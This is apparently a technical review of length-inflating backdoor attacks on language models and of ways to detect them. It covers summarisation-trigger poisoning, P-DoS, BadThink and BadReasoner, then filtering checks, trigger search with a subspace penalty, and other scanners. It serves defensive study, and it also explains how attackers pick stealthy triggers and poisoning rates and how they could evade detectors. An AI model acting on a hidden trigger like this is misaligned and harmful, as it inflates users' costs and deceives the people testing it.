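100% × average of |Mₚ(x, I_terse)| ÷ average of |M_c(x, I_terse)|.

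The stealth ratio ranged from 95% to 112%, so some poisoned models wrote slightly shorter summaries than clean ones. The largest deviation was 12% on CNN/DailyMail, or about eight tokens in a typical short summary. Someone who measured lengths only on requests without the trigger would have little reason to suspect any of these models.

### How much longer the summaries became

The table gives inflation rates for four open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. Each rate is an average over ten training runs with different random seeds and 200 documents that the models had not seen in training.

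| Dataset | Trigger | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-LexSum | One word | 672.7% | 681.4% | 618.4% | 642.5% |
| Multi-LexSum | Phrase | 675.4% | 726.8% | 671.3% | 701.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail | One word | 191.6% | 164.3% | 187.0% | 212.6% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Phrase | 228.8% | 219.5% | 191.5% | 197.6% |

The summaries became 6.2 to 7.3 times as long on Multi-LexSum and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long on CNN/DailyMail. With the three-word phrase, clean models wrote summaries that were 99.7% to 106.4% of their normal length. The 12-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable as the 0.6-billion-parameter model. This gives no reason to expect larger models to resist the attack, but the experiments did not include any model with more than 12 billion parameters.

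The length increase differs between the two datasets mainly because the ratio of long to short reference summaries differs. On Multi-LexSum, the short references average 30 tokens and the long ones 157, a ratio of 5.2. On CNN/DailyMail, they average 65 and 200, a ratio of 3.1. An attacker can therefore roughly control the increase by choosing the length of the poisoned responses.

The match is loose, though, since inflation was above the reference ratio on Multi-LexSum and below it on CNN/DailyMail. For Multi-LexSum, a better comparison is with clean models that are openly asked for length. When Li and colleagues replaced "tersely" with ten words such as "exhaustive" and "expanded", the clean models' summaries became 5.5 to 8.3 times as long. The hidden trigger's effect falls within that range, so the model appears to respond to it much as it would to a user asking for the long summary.

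On CNN/DailyMail, the trigger had only part of this effect. The published averages don't show whether it lengthened every summary somewhat or produced full-length summaries for some documents and short ones for the rest. Going by the reference lengths, a model that wrote full-length summaries for only 43% of documents would have an inflation rate of about 190%, and so would one that nearly doubled the length of every summary. Testers should allow for both cases, because a trigger that works on fewer than half of documents could fail on the first few prompts.

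### How good the long summaries are

The researchers scored the summaries in several ways to check that the models weren't filling space with invented details. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, and BERTScore compares their meaning. A separate language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance and for consistency with the source document.

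For Qwen3-0.6B on Multi-LexSum with the one-word trigger, the triggered summaries scored 0.465 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.447 for summaries the same model wrote when asked to be verbose. Consistency was 4.36 for the triggered summaries, 4.34 for the verbose ones and 4.26 for the terse ones. With every model, dataset and neutral trigger, the triggered summaries scored higher than the same poisoned model's terse summaries on both relevance and consistency. On Multi-LexSum, their ROUGE-L scores were never more than 0.08 below those of the verbose summaries.

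This is good evidence that the summaries stayed broadly faithful, but it doesn't show that every added detail was true. Nearly all the average consistency scores lie between 4.1 and 4.5. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers report no human ratings that could show whether it misses occasional errors.

The judge also had instructions to ignore length, so its ratings don't reflect the response's one error, which is giving a paragraph to someone who asked for a terse summary. Li and colleagues write that nothing about a triggered summary looks wrong. That is true of the text on its own, but less so when it is read alongside the request. A test of whether a model follows length instructions could catch this backdoor if some of its prompts contained the trigger.

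### When the trigger is a request for brevity

Few people would put "seriously" in front of a request for a summary, so another version of the attack uses a trigger word that honest users do write. The poisoned examples ask the model to summarise the text "briefly" instead of "tersely", and pair that request with the long summary. On Multi-LexSum, the instruction with "briefly" gave an inflation rate of 679% for Qwen3-0.6B and 713% for Qwen3-8B. The paper also prints scores for the Gemma models, but these are probably misplaced, because they closely resemble its CNN/DailyMail results and this experiment used only Multi-LexSum.

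The effect spread to adverbs that the attacker had not used, such as "succinctly" and "compactly". When the researchers substituted these, the poisoned models' summaries were almost as long as verbose ones. This is probably because language models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, so training that changes the response to one also changes the response to the others. "Tersely" still produced short summaries because 98% of the original terse examples remained in the training data.

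Clean models also wrote considerably longer summaries for these synonyms, though the increase was much smaller than in the poisoned models. "Tersely" was the only word for brevity in the clean data, so those models never learned in fine-tuning that "succinctly" also called for a one-sentence summary. Some of the 679% therefore reflects how a clean model would respond to "briefly". The figures for the neutral phrase need almost no such correction.

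The same feature of the data probably helped the attack. A real collection of instructions would include many clean examples in which "briefly" leads to a short reply, and these would counteract the poisoned ones. There is some evidence for this from an older kind of model. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) trained classifiers to label film reviews as negative if the review called a male actor strong. When they repeated the attack with synonyms of "strong", it worked better with words that were rare in the clean data. The summarisation experiments did not test whether poisoning 2% of the terse examples is enough when clean examples also use the trigger word.

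Other backdoors also respond to inputs related to their triggers. Yavuz and Gursoy tested their classifiers on words they had not used as triggers. At poisoning rates of 5% or more, the backdoor worked every time in BERT and RoBERTa. In some of the other models, it became less effective as the new word's meaning moved further from the trigger's. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) examined newer language models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile sentence. Fragments of the trigger often activated it, and some models also responded to phrases with a similar meaning. The extent of this varied between models, with no clear relation to their size.

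These were behavioural backdoors, but they support the idea that a trigger can be broader than the words in the poisoned examples. A tester may therefore find the backdoor with a word that is only close to the trigger, but blocking the exact word may not stop it.

### Accidental activation

Accidental activation is a problem for attackers who use many kinds of behavioural backdoor, because it could expose the attack. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes agents send private data to an attacker. On 5,000 general-purpose queries, single-word triggers accidentally activated it 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, and two-word triggers 0.2% to 0.3%. The remaining experiments used triggers of two or three words, partly to avoid such accidents.

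Accidental activation would help an attacker who wants to raise other people's costs. But a common trigger word is also more likely to appear in the buyer's tests, and in clean training examples that weaken the backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that their synonym trigger makes accidental activation very likely, but they don't measure how often people use such words when they ask for summaries.

### What the extra length costs

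A summary that is 6.7 times as long does not make the bill 6.7 times as high, because the customer also pays for the document that the model reads. Let I be the number of input tokens, O the usual number of output tokens, r the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token, and m the inflation rate written as a multiple. The trigger then raises the token bill for a request by

(m − 1) × rO ÷ (I + rO).

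Multi-LexSum averages 1,108 input tokens and 30 output tokens per request. Suppose an output token costs r = 5 times as much as an input token, as it does for Anthropic's current models and for Gemini 4 Neon on Google Cloud ($5.40 per million input tokens and $27 per million output tokens). A normal request then costs as much as 1,108 + 5 × 30 = 1,258 input tokens. The trigger lengthens the output to 201 tokens, which raises the cost to 1,108 + 5 × 201 = 2,113. The bill rises by about 68%, even though the output grows by 570%.

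The table compares this with other kinds of request. The short question has 13 tokens, which is the median length of a user's message in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models.

| Request | Input tokens | Output without trigger | Output with trigger | Rise in token bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal summary | 1,108 | 30 | 201 | 68% |
| News summary | 877 | 65 | 130 | 27% |
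| Short question, short reply | 13 | 30 | 201 | 525% |
| Legal summary, cached document | 1,108 | 30 | 201 | 416% |

With a short prompt, almost all of the bill is for output, so the bill rises by nearly 570%. This row is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only summarisation, where the input is always much longer than the output. In a chat application, the input usually also includes system instructions and earlier messages, which would reduce the percentage.

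Caching the prompt has a similar effect to shortening it. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price when Claude Opus 5.5 reads text from its cache, as it might when several users ask about the same document. The request then costs less, but output makes up a larger share of the cost, so the same 171 extra tokens raise the bill by 416%.

For an organisation that runs its own model, r is better understood as a ratio of energy or hardware time. Krupp and colleagues' energy ratio of about 160 would give an increase of roughly 460% for the legal summary, though batching would probably make the increase smaller in a busy service.

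The amounts are small. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, the trigger raises the cost of a legal summary from about $0.0050 to $0.0085, which adds roughly $3,400 per million triggered requests. If 5% of otherwise similar requests contained the trigger, the total bill would rise by 3.4%, which ordinary variation in use could easily hide.

The responses are also not long by the standards of ordinary chat. Replies in *ThoughtTrace* typically have around 561 tokens, more than twice the length of a triggered legal summary. A length alarm set high enough to allow normal chat replies would therefore miss these summaries. The results also don't show that the same method could turn a 561-token reply into a 3,800-token one, since the longest reference summaries in the experiments averaged only 200 tokens.

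## Checking fine-tuning data for examples that teach length

Anyone with the fine-tuning dataset can look for poisoned examples before training a model on it, but reading a random sample won't be enough. If Li and colleagues trained on every Multi-LexSum document, about 23 of their 2,258 examples were poisoned, and a reviewer who read 100 at random would have a 35% chance of seeing none of them. If the same 23 were among 100,000 examples, the chance would be 98%. Training on the larger dataset might still create the backdoor, because Souly and colleagues found with other backdoors that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

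A program therefore has to go through every example. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work. The researchers who designed the length attacks did not try to filter their own training data, so this section's claims about which check would find which attack are inferences from how they built it.

### Stop tokens, length and repetition

The reviewer can begin by checking the token sequences for responses with no end-of-sequence token, the usual sign of the triggered P-DoS attacks by Gao and colleagues. Truncated responses also lack the token, but they all end at the truncation limit, while a P-DoS response can end after five tokens. This check misses overthinking backdoors because their training responses end with the token.

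Sorting responses by length takes almost as little work. It works best within one kind of request, since 2,000 tokens may be normal for a program but not for a reply about a parcel. This check should find the 16,384-token reply in the GPT-4o attack and BadThink's longest traces. It would miss the very short P-DoS replies. It would also miss the poisoned summaries, which are no longer than the clean long summaries in the same dataset.

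Compressing a response reveals repetition, because repeated text shrinks far more than ordinary prose. This should find long loops, including the version of BadThink that copies the original reasoning several times. Counting is harder to find this way, and a 20-token reply is too short for compression to reveal much. But the P-DoS replies that repeat or count also ignore the question (one answers a question about a capital city with a row of identical letters), so a language model that rates whether each response answers its prompt should catch them.

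Training data for agents needs a separate search for endless loops and commands that wait a long time. When Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a coding agent's data, the trigger produced an endless loop in 22.6% of tasks on one benchmark and 97.8% on another.

### Text that recurs across examples

BadThink's poisoned traces share a long passage, which should be easy to find by searching for any run of 50 tokens that appears in several responses. The passage occurs 150 times when 30% of the 500 examples are poisoned, and 50 times at 10%, the lowest rate that Liu and colleagues tested. Their style classifier judged one trace at a time, so it could not detect the repetition. An attacker could write a different passage for each example, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model would still learn the backdoor.

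A search for duplicate responses could also expose the summarisation attack. A clean document has two different summaries, but the attacker leaves the verbose examples unchanged, so each poisoned document has the same long summary twice, under opposite instructions. The search should find about 23 of these pairs in Multi-LexSum. An attacker could defeat it by rewording the summaries, and it depends on having both a long and a short response for each document, which many real datasets don't include.

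For BadReasoner, the prompts are more revealing. Yi and colleagues describe making a poisoned copy of each chosen question at every trigger strength, which would leave prompts that differ only in how often a keyword appears. The clean control in their main experiment contained 300 original examples, so that experiment may have used different questions at each strength. Either way, a rare word repeated at the end of many prompts is easy to search for. The added reasoning also tends to open with stock phrases such as "Let's double-check", but clean traces contain these too.

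### Length requested and words that predict length

The summarisation attack is easiest to see when the reviewer compares each response with the length its prompt requests. Among the terse requests, poisoned responses should be about five times as long as honest ones on Multi-LexSum but only about three times as long on CNN/DailyMail, so poisoned and honest lengths would probably overlap more on CNN/DailyMail. The check also has to recognise different ways of asking for brevity, because a search for "tersely" alone would miss the version of the attack that uses "briefly". It can't be used on the many prompts that don't request a particular length.

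The last check looks for words or phrases in the prompt that predict a long response. For each word w, the reviewer can calculate

d(w) = average of log n with w − average of log n without w,

where n is the response length in tokens. A value of 0 means that the word makes no difference, and log 5 means that responses to prompts with the word are typically five times as long. The comparison should cover only prompts for the same task that request the same length. Otherwise, the instruction to be verbose would top the list for the summarisation data. It also helps to count words in the instruction separately from words in the document, since a lawsuit summary may well contain "seriously".

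Twenty-three examples are enough to distinguish a trigger word from a coincidence. If half the responses are long, a word unrelated to length that occurs in 23 prompts has about a 1 in 8 million chance of occurring only with long responses. Even with 50,000 candidate words, such a coincidence is unlikely. A word that occurs in three prompts has a 1 in 8 chance, so a trigger that rare would be hard to tell apart from the many unrelated words that fit the same pattern. A trigger based on writing style or sentence structure might not show up in word counts.

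### Signs left by the known attacks

| Attack | Poisoned share | Visible sign | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DoS on GPT-4o | 1 of 10 examples | One 16,384-token repetitive reply | Length, repetition |
| P-DoS with a trigger and a pattern | 1%; tested from 0.1% to 10% | No stop token; reply ignores the question | Stop token, relevance |
| P-DoS with a changed training loss | 1%; tested from 0.1% to 10% | Ordinary reply, with or without a stop token | Stop token, if it is missing |
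| P-DoS on agents | 1% for coding, 20% for the others | Endless loop, long wait or faulty product | Search of code and actions |
| BadReasoner | 200 of 300; 40 of 140 also worked | Repeated keyword; extra checks in the trace | Words that predict length |
| BadThink | 30%; tested from 10% to 40% | Same long passage in every poisoned trace | Shared passages |
| Long summaries | 2% of terse requests, 1% of all examples | Long reply to a terse request | Requested length |

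### Word counts tested on sentiment labels

Raghuram and colleagues tested a similar word count in 2024, on models that label film reviews as positive or negative. They gave each word the score

log [P(w | positive) ÷ P(w | negative)],

where each probability is the word's share of all words in reviews with that label. With the trigger in 5% of the positive reviews, the trigger word ranked first with a score of 2.71. The next word was "powerful", an honest sign of a good review, with 2.34. The researchers then inserted the top-ranked words into negative reviews and ran the fine-tuned model. The trigger changed 91% of the labels to positive, compared with 54% for "powerful", so this second step separated them more clearly.

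The method did much worse when the attacker changed the labels as well as the text. About 17 poisoned reviews were enough for an attack success rate above 95%, but the trigger ranked only 639th. With twice as many poisoned reviews, it ranked 149th. These ranks count from the negative end of the list, although the poisoned reviews had positive labels. The researchers may have counted these reviews under their original labels, which a defender would not know. Under the altered labels, the trigger word would have appeared about 21 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones. It still would not have stood out beside "powerful", which appeared 36 times in positive reviews and never in negative ones.

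The summarisation attack also replaces the response and uses a similar number of examples, so length checks may have the same problem. But the reviews already contained the word "seriously", while the clean summarisation instructions all follow fixed templates without it, so a word count should work better for summarisation. Raghuram and colleagues tested only sentiment and left summarisation to future work. They also note that an attacker could divide the poisoned examples among several synonyms, which would lower each word's score.

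### Filters based on the model's internal values

Other filters run each example through a model and look for unusual activations, the model's internal values. Activation clustering groups examples by their activations and treats a distinct group as suspect. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Li and colleagues cite both methods, which date from 2018, as ways to clean a training set, but did not test them on their attack.

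In *GradSentry* (2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues compared three newer filters on Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the training data poisoned. CUBE, which clusters hidden states, found 98% to 100% of the poisoned examples, but the reported scores imply that only 19% to 55% of the examples it removed were poisoned. GraCeFul, from *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), clusters gradients, which describe how each example would change the weights. It found 89% to 100% of the poisoned examples and removed almost no clean ones. GradSentry scores each gradient separately and found every poisoned example, but up to 46% of the examples it removed were clean.

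The two clustering methods did badly when more than half the data was poisoned, as in BadReasoner's main experiment. GradSentry still found every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues also tested ONION, which deletes words that make a prompt less fluent. It failed against a trigger based on writing style, leaving attack success rates of 93% to 99%.

None of these tests targeted length. Every attack Zhao and colleagues used added the same sentence, which contained a malicious link, to the answer. Question-answering datasets like theirs often have answers of only a few words, so the added sentence probably made the poisoned responses several times longer. GradSentry may partly have been detecting that difference in length.

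The mathematics makes this plausible. For the model's output layer, the gradient of a response with n tokens is

G = (p₁ − e₁)h₁ᵀ + … + (pₙ − eₙ)hₙᵀ,

where pₜ is the list of predicted probabilities at step t, eₜ has a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the hidden state. GradSentry measures how evenly the strength of G is spread over its 16 strongest directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each token contributes only one direction, so for n up to 16, the score cannot exceed log n ÷ log 16. A five-token reply can score at most 0.58. When the scores don't form two clear groups, the filter flags only those above 0.7, so it would miss a five-token P-DoS reply. An honest long answer has no such ceiling.

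In the summarisation attack, however, the poisoned response is identical to an honest one elsewhere in the data, so their gradients are probably similar except near the start, where the model has to begin either a short or a long summary. A filter might therefore keep both or remove both.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a paper on auditing instruction-tuned models for poisoning, cites two more filters from 2025. One is based on distances between examples of the same class, and the other on memorisation. The titles of the two filter papers refer to backdoors in general and don't mention length.

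### Honest long answers

Many words, such as "essay", "prove" and "extensively", predict long responses because prompts that use them require more text. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker would avoid words that are open requests for length. A reviewer can therefore set these words aside and focus on words whose meaning does not explain the long responses.

Some of those will still have an innocent cause. Suppose one contributor begins every prompt with "kindly" and writes thorough replies. The data would look much like the online shop's poisoned examples, and the model would learn the same link between the word and a long reply. Checking who supplied the examples may help to establish intent, but the reviewer can fix the data without knowing it, either by shortening the replies or by adding enough examples in which the same word leads to a short one.

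Removing only the examples linked to a suspicious word is better than deleting every long response, because fine-tuning on only the shorter responses would teach the model to stop early on requests that need a full answer. Keeping a copy of the removed examples makes it possible to train one model with them and one without, which would show whether they affect response length.

### When only the model is available

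A customer who downloads a finished model usually can't run any of these checks. Even if the publisher supplies a dataset, it may not be the one used to train the model. The customer could fine-tune the same base model on the supplied data and compare the two models' response lengths. A large difference would suggest that the publisher used different data or a different training method, but similar lengths would prove little unless the test prompts included the trigger.

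Li and colleagues consider it more practical to assume that the defender has no access to the training data, since this data is generally unavailable for commercial models. The defender then has to find evidence in the model itself, using a small set of clean examples that contain no clue to the trigger.

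## Testing a finished model for a hidden length trigger

Anyone who can run a finished model can look for a trigger by trying phrases and measuring the responses, but the number of possible phrases makes this difficult. The Qwen3 models' vocabulary contains about 41,000 English tokens, which can form some 69 trillion three-token sequences.

Li and colleagues released the only known detector for length backdoors together with their summarisation attack. The detector builds a phrase one token at a time, keeping the tokens that make the responses longest and correcting for words that openly ask for length. The tester needs access to the model's internal values and a small set of clean documents, each with a short and a long reference summary, but does not need the training data or a clean model.

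### Scoring phrases by the length they add

The search looks for a phrase z that makes the model answer a terse request at length. For each document xⱼ, the tester puts z in front of the instruction to summarise tersely and counts the tokens in the model's summary, |M(xⱼ, z)|. The score is the average excess over the short reference summary, which has lⱼ tokens:

ΔL(z) = average over j of (|M(xⱼ, z)| − lⱼ).

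To look for a trigger that is itself a request for brevity, such as "briefly", the tester replaces "tersely" with z instead of putting z in front of it.

Used alone, this score mostly finds words that normally make output longer. Li and colleagues scanned a Qwen3-0.6B model that they had poisoned on news summaries with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The single words that added the most length were "Expanded", "extensively", "Full" and "Detailed", which are not evidence of a backdoor because they also lengthen a clean model's summaries. The word "seriously", from the actual trigger, ranked 150th.

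### Subtracting the effect of an honest request

The correction is a penalty called class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which measures how similarly a candidate trigger and an explicit request for a verbose summary change the model's internal state. A word like "extensively" should change that state in roughly the same direction as the request, but a planted trigger might not.

Let φ(x, p) be the hidden state, a long list of numbers, that a chosen layer produces at the last token of a prompt with document x and instruction p. The penalty is

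C(z) = average over j and k of cos[φ(xⱼ, z) − φ(xⱼ, terse), φ(xₖ, verbose) − φ(xⱼ, terse)].

The first difference is the change that z makes to a terse request. The second is the change from a terse request to a verbose one. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, which is where "orthogonalization" comes from. The search then maximises

J(z) = ΔL(z) − λC(z),

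where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The table shows the effect on some of the words from the scan, with λ = 500.

| Word | Tokens added, ΔL | Penalty, C | ΔL − 500C | Rank by length alone | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded | 240.2 | 0.124 | 178.2 | 1 | 100 |
| extensively | 236.1 | 0.127 | 172.6 | 2 | 127 |
| Full | 236.1 | 0.150 | 161.1 | 3 | 492 |
| Csv | 232.2 | 0.070 | 197.2 | 20 | 1 |
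| Explain | 224.9 | 0.087 | 181.4 | 105 | 9 |
| seriously | 221.2 | 0.073 | 184.7 | 150 | 7 |

"Expanded" adds 19 more tokens than "seriously", but its larger penalty lowers its score by 25.5 points, so "seriously" overtakes it. The list is still noisy after the penalty. "Csv" comes first for no obvious reason, and "Explain", an ordinary request for a longer answer, rises into the top ten. But "seriously" now ranks high enough for the search to keep it.

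The penalty comes from earlier work by the same research group on models that classify text. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for phrases that made a model confidently give a wrong label. One of their models labelled film reviews and had a backdoor that turned negative labels into positive ones. Words that already sound positive, such as "Effective", filled the top of the list of candidate triggers, but the penalty raised the real trigger, "seriously", from 830th out of about 30,000 to second. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, and *CSO-LLM* leaves models that write free text to future work. Length backdoors are an easier case than other backdoors in free-text models, because the tester has a single number to maximise whatever the text is about.

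### Growing the phrase

The search scores every token in the vocabulary on its own and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of the ten with every token in the vocabulary, in every order, and keeps the ten best phrases. It repeats this step until adding a token improves the best score by less than 10%, then returns the best phrase of the previous length.

Ranking by length alone would have dropped "seriously" from the example at the first step, which keeps only ten tokens. The method also requires part of the trigger to have some effect alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often activate a backdoor, which suggests that this is common, but the first step would miss a phrase that worked only as a whole. The search would also miss triggers outside the English vocabulary, because it excludes those tokens.

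### Setting the threshold on poisoned copies

The tester declares the model poisoned if the phrase that the search returns, z*, adds more than a threshold number of tokens:

ΔL(z*) > θ.

The penalty guides the search but plays no part in this final comparison.

To choose θ without any known clean or poisoned models, the tester makes ten copies of the suspect model. The tester lightly fine-tunes five of them on random parts of the clean set. The other five get the same treatment, except that 2% of the terse examples carry a made-up two-token trigger and a long summary. That is three examples in a clean set of 150 terse examples, the number Li and colleagues used to repair their models.

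The tester first uses the poisoned copies to choose the layer for the penalty, picking the one where the known trigger looks least like an explicit request for a long answer. The tester then runs the search on all ten copies with several values of λ and picks the λ and θ that best recover the known trigger and separate the two groups.

If the suspect is already poisoned, the supposedly clean copies used in this procedure probably still contain the original backdoor. The search could find the backdoor's trigger in those copies, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them could also miss the suspect. Li and colleagues state that the procedure works the same way whether or not the suspect is poisoned. But they list one threshold for each base model and dataset, not one for each suspect, so their results may not test this case.

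The thresholds are hard to reconcile with the attack experiments. They are 220 added tokens for all four models on the legal summaries (Multi-LexSum) and 170 on the news summaries (CNN/DailyMail). In the attack experiments, the trigger typically lengthened a 30-token legal summary to about 200 tokens, an increase of only 170. The news model in the table should have added about 85 tokens with its full trigger, yet the scan measured an increase of 221 for "seriously" alone. That is also more than the attack tests allowed, because they capped news summaries at 256 tokens, which limits the average increase over a 65-token reference to about 190. The search probably ran with different settings, but the paper does not explain the difference. A tester should derive a new threshold instead of copying these.

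### How well it worked

Li and colleagues ran the detector on ten poisoned models for each combination of base model, dataset and trigger, and on ten clean models for each base model and dataset. They compared the detector with the same search without the penalty. The table gives the totals.

| Result | With CSO penalty | Length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models flagged, neutral triggers | 154 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
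| Poisoned models flagged, "briefly" | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Clean models flagged | 13 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Trigger tokens recovered, "seriously" | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Trigger tokens recovered, "Tell me seriously" | 212 of 240 | 87 of 240 |
| Trigger tokens recovered, "briefly" | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

In the "briefly" row for flagged models, the totals above use 10 for Gemma3-12B under both methods. The paper prints 100, which is impossible in a group of ten.

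Searching by length alone caught every poisoned model but also flagged 83% of the clean ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence of poisoning. Adding the penalty cut the false alarm rate to 16%, but the search then missed seven poisoned models, six with the three-token trigger and one with "briefly".

The news model in the earlier table shows why a search can raise an alarm without finding the trigger. One word added 199.7 tokens but ranked only 3,479th by the length it added. At least 3,478 other words therefore added as much or more, and any of them would have passed the threshold of 170. The penalty matters more for recovering the trigger phrase than for raising the alarm, and the tester needs the phrase to check the alarm and unlearn the backdoor.

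The 160 models cover only one task, one poisoning rate and two neutral triggers that share a word, so the test is less varied than the number of models suggests. The false-alarm rate for the "briefly" trigger is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues report a single set of results for clean models and do not specify whether the search placed phrases in front of "tersely" or in place of it. Other words for brevity made the clean models' summaries considerably longer, so a search that replaces "tersely" might flag more clean models.

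An attacker who knows about the penalty could choose a trigger that resembles an honest request. *CSO-LLM* tested the equivalent for film reviews. With "magnificent" as the trigger for a positive label, the phrase search detected all ten poisoned models, but with "fabulous magnificent" it detected none. The second trigger had a drawback for the attacker, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with a neutral trigger. A length trigger made of words like "full" and "detailed" would probably have a similar drawback. It would also gain the attacker little, since those words lengthen a clean model's answers anyway.

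### What an alarm means when few models are poisoned

A false-alarm rate of 16% is a serious problem if most of the models under test are clean. Suppose a company screens 1,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned. At the rates above, the detector flags nine or ten of the poisoned models and about 161 of the 990 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.01 × 0.9625) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9625 + 0.99 × 0.1625) = 5.6%,

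or about one in 18. Eighty clean models are also too few to pin down the false-alarm rate, which could plausibly lie anywhere between 10% and 26%. That would put the share of real alarms between 4% and 9%. With the length-only search it would be 1.2%, barely above the 1% that the company started with.

Nobody knows what share of models are poisoned, and it surely depends on where a model comes from. A tester who had reason to think that one in four models from some source was poisoned could expect about two-thirds of alarms on those models to be real.

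A pass is more informative. In the first example, passing lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,200. This result applies only to backdoors like those in the experiments.

Each alarm comes with a phrase, which the tester can try on a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. If the phrase openly asks for a longer response or triggers a quirk of the task, it should lengthen that model's responses too. Repeating the measurement on the flagged model won't expose a false alarm, because the phrase really does lengthen its responses even if the model is clean. A check that ruled out nine in ten false alarms and kept every real one would raise the share of real alarms from 6% to 37%.

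### What the search costs

Li and colleagues measure cost in units of T, the time to score every single token once. On one A100, a data-centre GPU, T was 12 to 17 minutes for Qwen3-8B. Extending ten phrases to length j takes 10j further scans, because the new token can go in any of j positions. A search that reaches length J therefore takes

T × [1 + 10(2 + 3 + … + J)].

Testing the suspect model for a three-token trigger takes 51 scans. Each of the ten copies has a two-token trigger or none, and takes 21 scans. The total is 51 + 210 = 261 scans, which would take 52 to 74 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 65 to 87 for Gemma3-12B. Ten GPUs could finish the Qwen3-8B test in five to seven hours, but screening 1,000 such models would take at least 52,000 GPU hours. If the same settings work for several suspects with the same base model and task, each further suspect needs only the 51 scans, or 10 to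 14 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B.

These figures are probably too low. Checking that a fourth token doesn't help takes another 40 scans, which brings the total for Qwen3-8B to between 60 and 85 hours. The scans must also have used very few documents. An A100 at its theoretical peak could process roughly 20,000 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model. In 17 minutes, that allows about 500 tokens for each of the 41,000 candidates, or two or three long summaries. Testing every candidate on 150 documents would take far longer.

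Testing reasoning models would take even more compute, since a trace of 3,000 tokens is about 15 times as long as a triggered legal summary. Traces also vary naturally, so each candidate would need more prompts. Li and colleagues tested only summarisation, so the detector's performance on backdoors like BadReasoner and BadThink is unknown.

A tester who does have a clean model could use much less computation by running one single-token scan on each model and comparing the results. Words like "extensively" lengthen both models' responses, so the comparison should reveal, without any penalty, which words lengthen only the suspect model's responses. Two scans of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour at the published speed. This method would miss triggers that need several words together, and no published experiment has tried it on a length backdoor.

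### Detectors for other kinds of backdoor

Several other methods examine finished models, but they were designed for behavioural backdoors. None is known to have been tested on an efficiency backdoor, so we can only infer how useful they would be for finding one from how they work.

The method most similar to the length search is a token look-up that Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, turn negative in tone or disparage a particular person. The tester knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data or clean model. The look-up inserts about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears.

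The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. The test was favourable because the researchers always added the real trigger to the list and inserted each token where the trigger had been in training. The look-up still did better than methods that use gradients to construct a trigger, which never recovered the real one.

Ranking the tokens by response length instead would turn the look-up into the first step of Li and colleagues' search, with the same problem of false leads. In one Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues removed most false leads by measuring how strongly the prompt and the model's weights interact in producing the behaviour. Unlike most other tokens, planted triggers reduced this interaction. To use the measure for length, a tester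 would first have to find an internal direction that represents length, as Hughes and colleagues did for refusal and sentiment.

BAIT, the scanner that detected few of the reasoning-skipping models, searches for the backdoor's target text rather than its trigger. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues assume that the trigger always produces the same target text. They append each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts, 20 by default, and let the model continue. If one token leads to the same continuation with high probability on every prompt, that continuation is probably the target. The tester needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

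On 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT might find BadThink if BadThink's triggered traces share an opening passage, but not a backdoor that lengthens summaries of different documents.

Other tests use the weights and need no trigger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned adapters that classify prompts as malicious or harmless. The test calculates the overall size of the weight changes in each part of the adapter, then how much this size varies between parts. This variation perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones when the base model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B. With the 7B version, the AUC fell to 0.65 because differences between random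 starting points outweighed the effect of poisoning. A threshold set at rank 16 also failed at two other adapter ranks, missing every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

The adapters gave one-word answers, so the experiments could not measure effects on output length. To find out whether a length backdoor leaves a similar mark, a tester would need clean and deliberately poisoned adapters with the same base model and rank.

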